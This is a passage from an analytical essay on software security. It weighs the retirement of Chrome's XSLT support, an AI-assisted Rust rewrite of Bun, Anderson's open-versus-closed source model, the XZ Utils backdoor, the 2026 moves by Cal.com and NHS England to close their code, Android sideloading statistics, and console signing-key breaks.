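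The polyfill also moves the risk from the browser to the websites that use it. It runs with the website's limited authority, so a memory error in it should give an attacker less access than one in the browser's own code. People who need XSLT can keep it, and the browser no longer has to expose libxslt to every page. Site owners, however, have to do some work that they did not need to do before.

Meyer (2025) points out in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* that browser makers had discussed removing XSLT in the early and mid-2010s. The eventual timetable for removal allowed more than a year of warning.

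| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Freed asks the group that maintains the HTML standard whether browsers should drop XSLT |
| October 2025 | Google publishes its plan, and Chrome starts to warn developers |
| March 2026 | Planned start of switching XSLT off in Chrome's test versions |
| 17 November 2026 | Chrome 158 turns XSLT off for ordinary users |
| 17 August 2027 | Exemptions for registered websites and company computers end |

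WindowsForum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026) gives a similar schedule for Microsoft's browser, with XSLT off by default from version 159 in December 2026. The makers of Firefox and Safari have also said they plan to remove it.

Most of the visible damage so far is cosmetic. Many websites used XSLT to make their sitemap, a list of their pages for search engines, readable for people. Search Engine Journal's *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn’t Broken* explains that search engines read the underlying file and do not need XSLT, so the sites' rankings are safe. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-written, found that 9 of 36 New Zealand sitemaps appeared as raw code.

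The problem was more serious for companies that used Microsoft's RD Web Access, a page through which employees open programs on a company server, because it relied on XSLT and could fail without it. A fix was still pending in October 2026, a month before the switch-off, according to WindowsForum's *RD Web Access Fails in Edge and Chrome When XSLT Is Disabled* (2026). IT之家's *谷歌 Chromium 下月移除 XSLT 支持，恐影响远程桌面 Web 访问* (2026) describes the workarounds Microsoft offered in the meantime. Administrators could turn XSLT back on for a while, use a newer web client, or open the page in Edge's Internet Explorer mode. That mode might ask to run ActiveX, a 1990s technology that is even older than XSLT and has a bad security record of its own.

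On 9 November, eight days before the switch-off, Google fixed a flaw in Chrome's XML component that attackers were already using. Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* credits the security researcher Arni Hardarson with reporting it and places it in libxslt. He said AI had "helped a lot" and that visiting a malicious page was enough to trigger the bug. Attackers could not take over a computer with this flaw alone, because Chrome limits what the code that handles web pages can reach.

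Reports differ on who found the exploited flaw, and its age is uncertain. International Business Times' *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) credits an anonymous researcher with finding it and Hardarson with finding a second flaw in the same component. Infobae's *Google corrigió una falla de Chrome que ya usaban atacantes* (2026) reports that Google credited both people with finding the exploited flaw, and notes that the figure of 27 years comes from Hardarson, not from Google. That figure is the age of the library, and the faulty lines may be younger.

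Even so, this is good evidence for premise 3, since attackers seem to have used a feature that almost nobody needed while it was being removed. The long notice protected site owners but also gave attackers more time. But the XSLT flaw was one of eight that attackers exploited in Chrome in 2026 before Google had a fix. Of the others that International Business Times lists, two were in the engine that runs JavaScript and one was in the code for WebGPU, a recent graphics feature. Removing XSLT would not have fixed those three, which suggest that attackers target code under active development at least as readily as old code.

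### Growing a secure system inside the old one

Browser makers could remove XSLT because so few sites used it. Removal would not work for something like the basic design of Windows, because a huge number of programs depend on it. In their book *Gaming the Future*, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann propose a "genetic takeover" instead. The term comes from a theory about the origin of life, in which an early genetic material, perhaps clay crystals, supported the growth of another that eventually replaced it.

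A new, more secure system would start inside the existing one and work with it, so nobody would have to give up their old programs right away. It would gain users by being good at something they wanted. As more of their work moved over, they would rely on the old system less, until they could do without it. Personal computers began similarly, as an addition to the larger machines companies already had.

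The web browser is a partial example. It developed inside Windows and other systems, and people now use websites for many jobs that once needed an installed program with all the user's authority. But people adopted it mainly because websites were convenient. The browser still runs on top of Windows, so an attacker who controls Windows controls the browser too. The browser also now has its own installed base, which is why it still supported a language from 1999 in 2026.

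A takeover can also happen piece by piece within one program. Google writes new Android code in safer languages while the old code matures or disappears, and it does some of the same in Chrome. Root.cz's *Chrome 155 přichází se zapnutou podporou formátu JPEG XL* reports that the browser's decoder for JPEG XL, an image format turned on for everyone in version 155, is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Google said it chose Rust because image decoders process untrusted data from the network. The decoder still adds some attack surface, but with less risk of the memory errors that libxslt was prone to.

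These gradual methods take years, and while both systems are running, the new one does not protect anyone from flaws in the old one. The old system may also never be removed.

### Cheaper rewriting with AI

Companies have usually kept old code partly because rewriting it was slow and expensive. AI may be changing that. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig to Rust. He ported 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, doing much of the work with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

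Sumner wanted to stop a long run of crashes. Bun mixes automatically managed memory with memory that programmers manage by hand, and mistakes are easy to make where the two meet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* recounts that he first planned stricter coding rules in Zig, but disliked the idea because the rules would be awkward to use and guarantee nothing. He then spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and they recorded the results in a guide. The port was largely mechanical, and Bun's existing tests checked it.

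Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that replacing the half a million lines of Zig would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per line. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new version since 17 June 2026 and starts 10% faster on Linux. Otherwise, he writes, hardly anyone noticed the change.

It shows that AI can make a large port quick and affordable, at least for a team that knows the program well and has good tests. It shows much less about security. Tests mostly check that a program does what its users want, while attackers look for behavior nobody thought to test. Safe Rust rules out many memory errors, but programmers can switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", and a close copy of code that managed memory by hand may need many such sections. Running without incident for a few months in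 one product also doesn't test security the way deliberate attempts to break in would.

The code-age studies also give reason for caution about a port, because it replaces old code already tested in use with new code. Rust should prevent many of the memory errors that new code would otherwise contain, but it does not prevent a missing password check or a misread message. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, recalls Sumner as someone who moved fast and took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, producing mediocre engineering. Sumner accepts that other users of Zig did not have Bun's bugs. If some of the trouble came from how the team worked, a new language will remove only part of it.

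Bun was also an easier case than many old systems because one team controlled all the code and could replace the inside without changing how other programs used it. An AI port of libxslt might likewise have removed memory errors while keeping every old page working. Porting NTLM to Rust, however, would leave its main weakness in place, because the machines at both ends would still accept a stolen hash instead of a password.

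## Visible source and designs: do they help defenders or attackers more?

Bun is open source, so both outside programmers and attackers can read the new Rust code and look for mistakes. None of the four premises depends on visible source, but visible source supports a common reply to the whole argument, that openness also protects. If enough people read a platform's code and report its flaws, the platform might be safer than a locked one even though it runs anyone's programs.

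### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system must not need to be kept secret, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

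Part of the reason is the third requirement, that users must be able to change the key. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people often forget this. Suppose an army has 500 cipher machines and the enemy captures one. If the army relied only on secret keys, it can issue new ones that day, but if it relied on a secret mechanism, it has to replace all 500 machines. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any system should have few secrets, and that they should be easy to replace.

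Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the enemy has the plans, but they don't have to publish them, and publishing them doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. The principle covers secrets that a designer relies on, whereas most software flaws are mistakes that the designer doesn't know about. A company can follow the principle by relying only on the secrecy of keys and passwords, and still keep its source private to slow down anyone searching for mistakes.

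Kerckhoffs made a separate case for public study. He showed readers how to break the ciphers of his day, and argued that officers would keep making blunders until they learned to break ciphers themselves.

### Anderson's symmetry model

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson (2002) concluded that, under standard assumptions about software testing, making flaws easier to find by making source visible helps attackers and defenders equally.

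His model starts with a program that has many flaws, some of which turn up often in testing and some very rarely. Testers fix each flaw when they find it. A flaw that turns up *r* times an hour on average has a probability of e^(−*rt*) of surviving *t* hours of testing. After those *t* hours, the common flaws have mostly gone and the very rare ones hardly ever appear, so most of the remaining danger comes from flaws that turn up about once in *t* hours. Over a wide range of *t*, the rate at which more testing would find flaws is roughly:

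E ≈ K/*t*

K depends on how good the code was at the start. Doubling the testing halves the rate.

Now suppose that without the source it takes λ times as long to find any flaw. An attacker who lacks the source finds flaws at a rate of only K/(λ*t*). But if the defenders lacked it too, their *t* hours removed only as many flaws as *t*/λ hours would have removed with it. Putting *t*/λ in place of *t* gives:

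E ≈ K ÷ (λ × *t*/λ) = K/*t*

The two λs cancel. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the paper, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems. The table uses λ = 4, K = 10 and 10,000 hours of testing by the defenders.

| Who can read the source | What the defenders' testing is worth, in hours with the source | Average time for an attacker to find a flaw |
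|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Neither side | 2,500 | 1,000 hours |
| Only the defenders | 10,000 | 4,000 hours |
| Only the attacker, who stole it | 2,500 | 250 hours |

A company that keeps its source private wants to be in the row where only the defenders can read it. Anderson replies that a company may have dozens of testers with the source, but tens of thousands of outsiders test the product without it before release. Even if λ is as high as 100, the outsiders' testing soon outweighs the staff's, so the product ends up close to the row where neither side has the source. This argument is doubtful for security flaws, since ordinary users rarely send a program malicious input. Anderson himself notes that security testing works much better when the testers are hostile.

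The model assumes here that outsiders contribute nothing useful without the source. With private source, the company's 10,000 hours of testing hold an attacker off for 4,000 hours on average. Publishing the source removes the attacker's handicap, so the same protection would take 40,000 hours of testing, 30,000 of them from outsiders. In general, outsiders must contribute λ − 1 times as much testing as the company to break even. If λ were only 1.2, they would need to add 2,000 hours. Publishing therefore helps defenders most when many outsiders examine the code and hiding it would barely slow an attacker.

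### What upsets the balance

The symmetry is exact only if a system has many independent flaws, testers find them at random, and developers repair each flaw as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson expected real systems to violate these conditions and treated the theorem as a guide to which differences matter.

Volunteers tend to fix the failures that annoy them, so few may study something as dull as the Linux code that controls smartcard readers, while a hostile government might study it closely. But a large community may include somebody happy to do the dull work. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's public code for about two years before anyone reported it. Technology companies then paid for better maintenance, but, according to the sarahbmyers essay *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, the money came in moments of crisis and was never enough.

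Hidden designs can also go unexamined. For about 20 years, banks used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective. Obscurity delayed the attacks, but it also let banks depend on a design that had faced little hostile testing.

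Very rare flaws favour the attacker whether or not the source is public. In Anderson's example, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is about one in a thousand.

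The speed of repairs matters too. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws for which a patch already existed. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, because they can read the change in open-source software or compare the old and new programs in closed software. People who install updates late may therefore be worse off after a flaw becomes public, at least for a while.

Companies may also have reasons not to fix a flaw. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to act before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. When the source is visible, an outsider can show exactly what is wrong and perhaps write the fix. Programmers may also take more care over code that strangers will read, which would lower K.

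Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year in the early 2000s. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so the formula suggests it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He inferred that Linux had better code initially or more effective testing. The comparison is only weak evidence that visible source helps defenders, because the two systems differed in many other ways and the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on who was looking for them.

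### XZ Utils: gaining trust and getting caught

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For years its main maintainer was an unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in harmless, often useful changes. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) quotes emails from other people, probably invented, who complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time and arranged for Google's automated testing service to send its bug reports to Tan.

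In February 2024, Tan added a backdoor to XZ that targeted the SSH remote-login server. SSH did not use XZ, but several Linux distributions had modified their SSH server so that it loaded part of XZ. On those systems, anyone with a particular secret key could run commands without logging in.

Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it was only in the release packages that Tan built. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, point out that such packages normally differ from the repository, so an extra file was easy to overlook.

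Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor without setting out to review XZ. He noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and disclosed the backdoor publicly on 29 March 2024, when it had reached few systems beyond pre-release versions of Linux.

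Tan exploited the project's openness to new maintainers, which is separate from visible source because a project can publish its code and still refuse all outside changes. Hiding the source doesn't keep infiltrators out. In 2020, attackers put malicious code into updates for SolarWinds' network software, whose source was not public.

Visible source helped Freund more than it helped Tan. Freund could inspect XZ himself and show other people what he had found, whereas with a closed product he might have had to report a half-second delay to the vendor and hope that it investigated. But nobody had caught the backdoor by reading the code, and he might have missed a slightly faster one. One lucky discovery also doesn't show how many similar attacks have gone unnoticed.

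Reviewing public code protects people only if the programs they run were built from that code. After the XZ attack, Arch Linux began building XZ directly from the project's repository, which leaves out files that exist only in a release package. A stronger check is a reproducible build, in which several people independently build the same source and confirm that their copies match exactly. This would still miss malicious code in the repository itself, but reviewers would at least be reading the code that went into the program.

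### Looking for spyware on a closed phone

Someone who suspects spyware on a phone needs to examine that particular phone, and published source code helps only a little. On a PC, an investigator can run a tool with full rights that lists every running program and copies the whole disk. No ordinary iPhone app has that much access. When the security company Kaspersky noticed suspicious traffic from its own employees' iPhones in 2023, it could not inspect the running phones from the inside, so it used backups and network records. It found spyware that had arrived in iMessage attachments and did not require anyone to open them.

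A locked-down phone blocks many hostile programs, but it also blocks tools that could find the ones that get through. Apple warns people it believes spyware has targeted, and it can look for signs of attack across far more phones than any outside researcher can. But outsiders have little way to judge how many attacks Apple misses.

Google publishes the core of Android's source code, but when Amnesty International searched phones for Pegasus spyware in 2021, its investigators found more usable traces on iPhones, because ordinary Android phones kept fewer records. Higher counts of infected iPhones may therefore partly reflect better evidence. Detailed logs that an owner can export may be more useful than source code for detecting spyware.

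Giving investigators a tool that can read everything on a phone would make spyware easier to find, but spyware could be disguised as that tool, consistent with premise 1. Exported logs are less risky because they don't let anyone change the phone, although spyware that has taken full control may be able to alter the logs before they are exported.

### What a published chip design can prove

Outsiders who have a chip's plans can look for mistakes and backdoors in the design, and can sometimes prove mathematically that the circuit follows its specification. These checks don't show that the chip a buyer receives matches the plans. Several companies may turn the design into a physical layout, manufacture the chip and package it, and a dishonest person at any stage could change it.

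In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan showed how small such a change can be. They added a tiny circuit that stored a little electric charge each time the processor performed an unusual operation. If a program repeated the operation often enough, the charge built up until the circuit gave the program full rights. In normal use, the charge leaked away and the chip behaved correctly.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger like this. If only one 64-bit number activates a backdoor, a tester trying a billion numbers a second could take up to 585 years to find it.

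A laboratory can open a chip and compare it with the published layout under an electron microscope, but this usually destroys the chip, so buyers have to inspect a sample and trust the rest. If a factory altered one chip in a hundred, a buyer who opened fifty would have only about a 40% chance of opening an altered one. Even then, the inspector would have to recognise the change.

Some security researchers propose using field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose owners configure the circuits after buying them. The owner can load a published processor design and choose a different random layout for each device. The factory then cannot know which part of a chip will do which job, so planting a backdoor in the right place is much harder. Processors built this way cost more and usually run more slowly than ones manufactured with fixed circuits.

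Published plans are still useful, because without them an inspector has nothing to compare the chip with. But hardware has no easy equivalent of a reproducible build, so it is much harder to rule out the kind of difference between the published and delivered versions that Tan exploited.

### The 2026 dispute over AI and published code

In April 2026 the appointment-booking company Cal.com stopped publishing the code behind its service, which had been open for five years. Pumfleet explains in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that breaking into an application used to take a skilled person a lot of time, while AI can now scan a public codebase systematically. Cal.com had also found that different AI security products reported different flaws, so it could not tell when its code was safe. It kept a separate open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists. Pumfleet calls the decision imperfect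 and hopes the company can reverse it one day.

England's health service, NHS England, made a similar decision soon afterwards. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports guidance that made all NHS England's source code repositories private by default from 11 May. According to PSL Hub, a patient-safety website, the guidance followed a warning from researchers with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, who had found that it could expose serious flaws in software the NHS used. One of them, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said that closing the code would not improve security.

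NHS England described the closure as temporary while it assessed what AI could do. Open Source For You's *Open Source Policy Reversal At NHS England Amid AI Driven Security Push* quotes the security expert Saif Abed, who thought this sensible but wanted a transparent, funded plan for what came next. Anderson's model partly supports the closure, because its symmetry holds only after testing has settled down. He also expected a new kind of attack to be quicker to try on published code, so hiding the code could give NHS England time to fix the flaws that a new tool makes easy to find.

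The open-source advocate Terence Eden objects in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that other people have already copied the NHS's code. If so, closing a repository hides only later changes, and an old copy stays useful to attackers until programmers have replaced much of the code. Cal.com therefore has a better case for closing its code than the NHS, because its private version already includes major rewrites of how it handles sign-in and user data.

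On 14 May, the UK government's digital officials published guidance titled *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It accepts that publishing code can modestly speed up an attacker's analysis, perhaps more so with AI, but finds that the main danger comes from having flaws and being unable to fix them quickly. Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, quotes the guidance's main recommendation, which is to keep code open by default and close it sparingly. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, add that NHS England published no analysis of the threat behind its retreat from open source, and that no evidence shows the retreat took any meaningful advantage away from attackers.

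Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and so has an interest in the debate, makes a broader case for openness in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The paper divides the race against attackers into finding a flaw, confirming it, coordinating a response and distributing the fix. With closed software, one company has to do all four, and nobody else can easily step in if that company is slow or has gone out of business. Hugging Face also expects companies that reward programmers for shipping features quickly to use AI to write more flawed code that only those companies can fix.

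Its other main claim is that secrecy protects less than it used to, because AI increasingly helps people work out what a program does from its compiled code. A reader commenting at FOSS Force (2026) goes further, predicting that practically all software will soon be open source in effect. In Anderson's terms, λ would fall towards 1. Eden thinks AI tools are already as effective against closed software as against open software.

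These claims fit downloaded software much better than a service like Cal.com. An attacker who has a copy of a program can study it for as long as they like, but one attacking a website has only its responses to work from, and the owner can notice and block repeated probing. Hiding a website's source may therefore still slow an attacker considerably, even if hiding a printer driver's source does not.

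Both sides are much more confident about how well AI finds flaws without source code than the evidence justifies. Pumfleet's example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which AI found in published code, so it doesn't show how much harder the search would have been without the source. Hugging Face gives no measurements either. In a 2016 contest held by the US research agency DARPA, automated systems found and repaired flaws without source code, but the programs were small and written for the contest. A useful experiment would give one current model the same large program with and without source code, allow it the same amount of computing each time, and count the real flaws it found.

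Easier searching also lets defenders test more. A company can run AI on its private source for thousands of hours, which brings it closer to the row in Anderson's table where only the defenders can read the code. This is probably the best argument for keeping source private. But outsiders can run AI on public code too, and they may supply the extra hours of testing needed for publishing to help defenders. Defenders must also fix the flaws that are found. If finding and exploiting flaws is easier than fixing them, as *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* suggests, a small project could receive more reports than its maintainers can handle, and publishing its code would help attackers more until somebody pays for the repairs.

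Anderson wanted studies of a program that had split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com and Cal.diy now somewhat resemble such a split, but the company rewrote important parts of the closed version, which also holds the customer data attackers would want most. Either of these, rather than access to the source, could explain any difference in break-ins.

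## Locked platforms: what closing a system buys and who decides

Locking a platform can stop people from running hostile programs on it, which hiding source code, as Cal.com did, does not do. The maker of a locked platform decides which programs may run and which functions they may use, which removes much of the flexibility that premise 1 is about. If premise 1 is true, device owners should be safer. It is harder to say how much safer, partly because the companies with the best data also profit from the locks.

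### How a maker locks a device

A locked device depends on digital signatures. The maker reduces a program to a short fingerprint and combines it with a private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. If somebody changes even a single byte, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

On a phone or console, the checks begin when the power comes on:

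1. The processor runs a small program that the factory fixed permanently in the chip, along with the means to recognise the maker's public key.
2. That program checks the signature on the next one, the boot loader, and stops if the signature is wrong.
3. The boot loader checks the operating system.
4. The operating system checks each app before running it.

A device with an altered operating system therefore won't start. Many PCs make similar checks up to step 3, but their owners can usually add their own keys or turn the checks off, which owners of locked devices can't do.

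A valid signature shows who approved a program, but not that the program is harmless. Android requires a signature on every app, but developers make their own keys and need nobody's approval. The signature mainly ensures that an update comes from whoever made the original app, and it can't do that if the key isn't secret. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) found that 1.8 million of the 12 million devices studied had apps that their developers had signed with sample keys from Android's public source code. Anyone could download those keys and sign a replacement for one of the apps.

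Store review also judges the program itself. Apple checks each iPhone app against its rules on security, privacy and quality before allowing it into the App Store. In the European Union, where Apple has had to allow apps from outside its store, those apps still need a lighter check called notarization, which Landis and colleagues note includes all of the store's security rules. Apple notarizes Mac programs too, but that check is automated and much more limited. The developer can then offer the program on an ordinary website.

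Makers also reserve some functions for their own products, and passing review does not give other companies' apps access to them. For years, only Apple's wallet could use an iPhone's contactless chip to pay in shops, and every iPhone browser had to use WebKit, Apple's software for displaying web pages.

### Google's malware figures

Google's case for tightening control over Android relies heavily on one statistic about sideloading, or installing an app from outside the official store. Google (2025) reported finding "over 50 times more malware" from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. About seven months later, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) raised the figure to over 90 times. Both figures come from Google's own analysis, and Google didn't explain its method in either announcement. The later announcement also refers to "sideloaded sources" without the word "internet",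 so the increase may partly reflect a change in what Google counted.

It is unclear whether the figure is a rate or a count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate* treats it as a rate, with malware more than 90 times as frequent among sideloaded apps. Malwarebytes' *Developer verification* treats the earlier figure as a count, with 50 times more malware in total coming from sideloaded sources.

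Suppose it is a rate per install. Let *r* be how many times likelier a sideloaded install is to carry malware, and *s* the share of installs that people sideload. Then:

sideloading's share of infections = *rs* ÷ (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

If *r* is 90 and people sideload 5% of their apps, the share is 4.5 ÷ 5.45, or about 83%. The result depends heavily on both numbers.

| How many times riskier a sideloaded install is | Share of infections, if 5% of installs are sideloaded | Share of infections, if 1% are |
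|---|---|---|
| 90 | 83% | 48% |
| 50 | 72% | 34% |
| 5 | 21% | 5% |

If the figure is a count of infections, sideloading causes 90 out of every 91, or 99%, however common sideloading is. On that reading, if 5% of installs were sideloaded, each would be 1,710 times as risky as an install from Google Play. Google might instead have counted distinct malicious apps, so that a thousand versions nobody installed would add a thousand to the total.

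None of these readings gives the actual chance of infection. If one Google Play install in 100,000 carried malware, a rate 90 times higher would mean about one sideloaded install in 1,100. If the Google Play rate were one in ten million, the sideloaded rate would be about one in 110,000, which most people would probably accept.

Kotzias and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They used records from June to September 2019, collected from people who had installed a security company's software. Two of the three researchers worked for NortonLifeLock, which sells such software. They called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. Of apps from Google Play, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other stores (about five times the rate) and 3.8% from web downloads (about six times).

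Even the five-fold gap depends on what one counts. Other stores supplied 5.7% of all installs and 10.4% of unwanted ones, while Google Play supplied 87% and 67%. By those shares, an install from another store was only about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. The five-fold figure seems to count apps instead of installs, which would give an app that hardly anyone installed as much weight as a popular one.

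Google Play had a low rate of unwanted installs but delivered two-thirds of them, because people used it so much. Blocking every other store would have prevented about a tenth of unwanted installs, assuming nobody installed an equally bad app from Google Play instead. Another 6% came through software from phone makers and network operators, which usually comes with the phone.

The study doesn't refute Google's figures, because about 60% of the unwanted files were potentially unwanted programs, such as ones that show abusive advertising, and Google may have counted only more harmful software. The study is also seven years old and includes relatively few phones from China and Indonesia. But it shows that stores differ greatly in safety. Amazon's and Vivo's were almost as safe as Google Play, while users of some other large stores were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app. How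 well a store checks its apps may therefore matter more than whether the platform's maker owns it.

### Identifying developers instead of banning sideloading

Google has chosen to identify developers instead of ending sideloading. Under its developer verification scheme, developers prove who they are and register their apps, including those they distribute outside Google Play. The scheme does not check what the apps do. TechRepublic's *Google Tightens Android Sideloading* (2026) quotes Mishaal Rahman of Google as saying this will make it much harder for criminals to come back quickly with another harmful app after Google removes the first.

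The checks began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, on certified devices with Android 7 or newer. Google had planned to cover every app in those countries from that date, but narrowed the first phase to seven stores. These include Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, the scheme will go worldwide from January 2027, starting with the same stores and extending to every source over several months.

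People can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. The owner taps the phone's build number seven times to reveal a hidden menu, turns on a setting, and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. The phone then restarts, and after 24 hours the owner can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Installing from a computer with the Android Debug Bridge, a programmers' tool, avoids the wait.

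The delay targets scams in which a caller persuades someone to install a malicious app and talks them through each step. Restarting the phone ends the call and any remote session, and the victim then has a day to think or ask somebody else. But the caller can call back the next day, and an owner who chooses the indefinite setting is no longer protected by the delay when installing later apps.

Identity checks also work only if new identities are hard to get. Kotzias and colleagues found that one developer of unwanted apps had many Google Play accounts under different company names. If Google closed one account, the apps in the others could stay. Stricter checks should make extra accounts more expensive, but a criminal can still pay somebody else to register.

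The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers will have to pay Google, accept its terms, provide government identification and list all their apps, even if they never use its store. Students and hobbyists can avoid the fee and the identity check, but can then distribute an app to at most 50 devices. Registered apps already account for over 99% of installs, so there is little disruption for most people, but that doesn't help developers who have good reason to stay anonymous.

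The campaign also exaggerates when it claims that the change "irrevocably blocks" people's right to run the software they choose, since the advanced flow still exists. Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* quotes the campaign's better argument, which is that Google delivers the advanced flow through Google Play Services, a component it can update separately from Android. Google could therefore restrict or remove the option later without asking anyone. A petition against the scheme had more than 318,500 signatures when Cybernews reported on it.

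A staged rollout could provide better evidence than the 50-fold and 90-fold figures, because researchers could compare the change in fraud in the four countries with the change elsewhere. Android Authority reports that Google chose these countries partly because fraudulent apps had hit them hard, so researchers would need to account for the possibility that fraud there might fall anyway, as it often does after an unusually bad year. They will also learn little from the first phase about apps that people download directly from websites, because it doesn't cover them.

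### Attacks that get past the lock

In 2023, Kaspersky found spyware on its employees' iPhones that had infected the phones without an app store or any mistake by the owner. A signature check examines code as the phone loads it, so the check does not stop a malformed message from taking over the signed program that reads the message. The attacker can then try to exploit other flaws to get past the phone's other limits.

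Locking the phone still makes such attacks harder. Spyware that exists only in memory disappears when the phone restarts, and the start-up checks make it difficult to leave a permanent copy in the operating system. Attacks that work on an up-to-date phone are expensive to develop, and their owners tend to use them sparingly to avoid revealing the flaws they exploit. Closing a platform therefore protects ordinary people from cheap, widespread malware better than it protects journalists from government spyware.

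Locking a platform can also give people a reason to attack it. Sony released the PlayStation 3 in 2006 with a feature that let owners install Linux, but it blocked Linux from using some of the hardware. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz announced that he had used Linux to get past those limits. Sony removed the feature in April, citing security. That December a group called fail0verflow explained at a conference in Berlin how it had worked out private keys that Sony used to sign programs.

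Sony's signing method needs a new random number for each signature, but Sony had reused the same one. Real signatures use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, but small numbers can show the mistake without it:

signature = (*z* + *r* × *d*) ÷ *k*

Here *z* is the program's fingerprint, *d* is the private key and *k* is the random number. The value *r* is public and depends on *k*. Suppose *d* = 7, *k* = 3 and *r* = 5. A program with fingerprint 10 gets the signature (10 + 35) ÷ 3 = 15, and a program with fingerprint 4 gets (4 + 35) ÷ 3 = 13.

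An attacker can see every number except *d* and *k*. The fingerprints differ by 6 and the signatures by 2, so *k* = 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The private key is then *d* = (15 × 3 − 10) ÷ 5 = 7. Anyone who has it can sign any program, and the console will accept that program as Sony's.

The group argued that most people who break into consoles want to run their own programs, and that pirates then use their work. They thought the PlayStation 3 went unbroken for so long because it let hobbyists run Linux, and that it was broken soon after because Sony removed Linux in the April update. The timing fits, but Hotz's attack came before that update and used Linux, so the feature had also helped attackers, as expected from premise 1. Pirates don't always need hobbyists either. In 2006 people altered the software in the Xbox 360's disc drive so that the console would play copied games, which didn't help anyone who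 wanted to write programs for it.

As a compromise, Microsoft let Xbox One owners run their own programs from 2016 in a separate mode, away from the games that pirates wanted to copy. The console resisted attack for years, but its hardware was also much better protected than that of earlier consoles, so it is hard to tell how much the separate mode helped.

### When a company says that openness would be unsafe

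Landis and colleagues sort companies' security objections to interoperability into three kinds.

| Concern | Situation | What the company would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Two systems have no secure way to connect | Design one, if that is possible | Encrypted messaging services |
| Vetting | Outside products could already run, but the company's policy restricts them | Decide which to admit, and check them | App stores |
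| Hybrid | Only the company's own products can use a function | Build secure access for others, and decide who gets it | Contactless payments on iPhones |

Technical reasoning can sometimes settle an engineering concern, for example by showing that no known method would preserve a particular guarantee. On its own, it can't settle a vetting concern. The only foolproof way to protect a phone from outside software is to allow none, but hardly anyone would buy that phone, so every maker accepts some risk. An engineer can estimate how much malware a check would stop, but deciding whether that benefit justifies keeping out a rival store takes more than technical reasoning.

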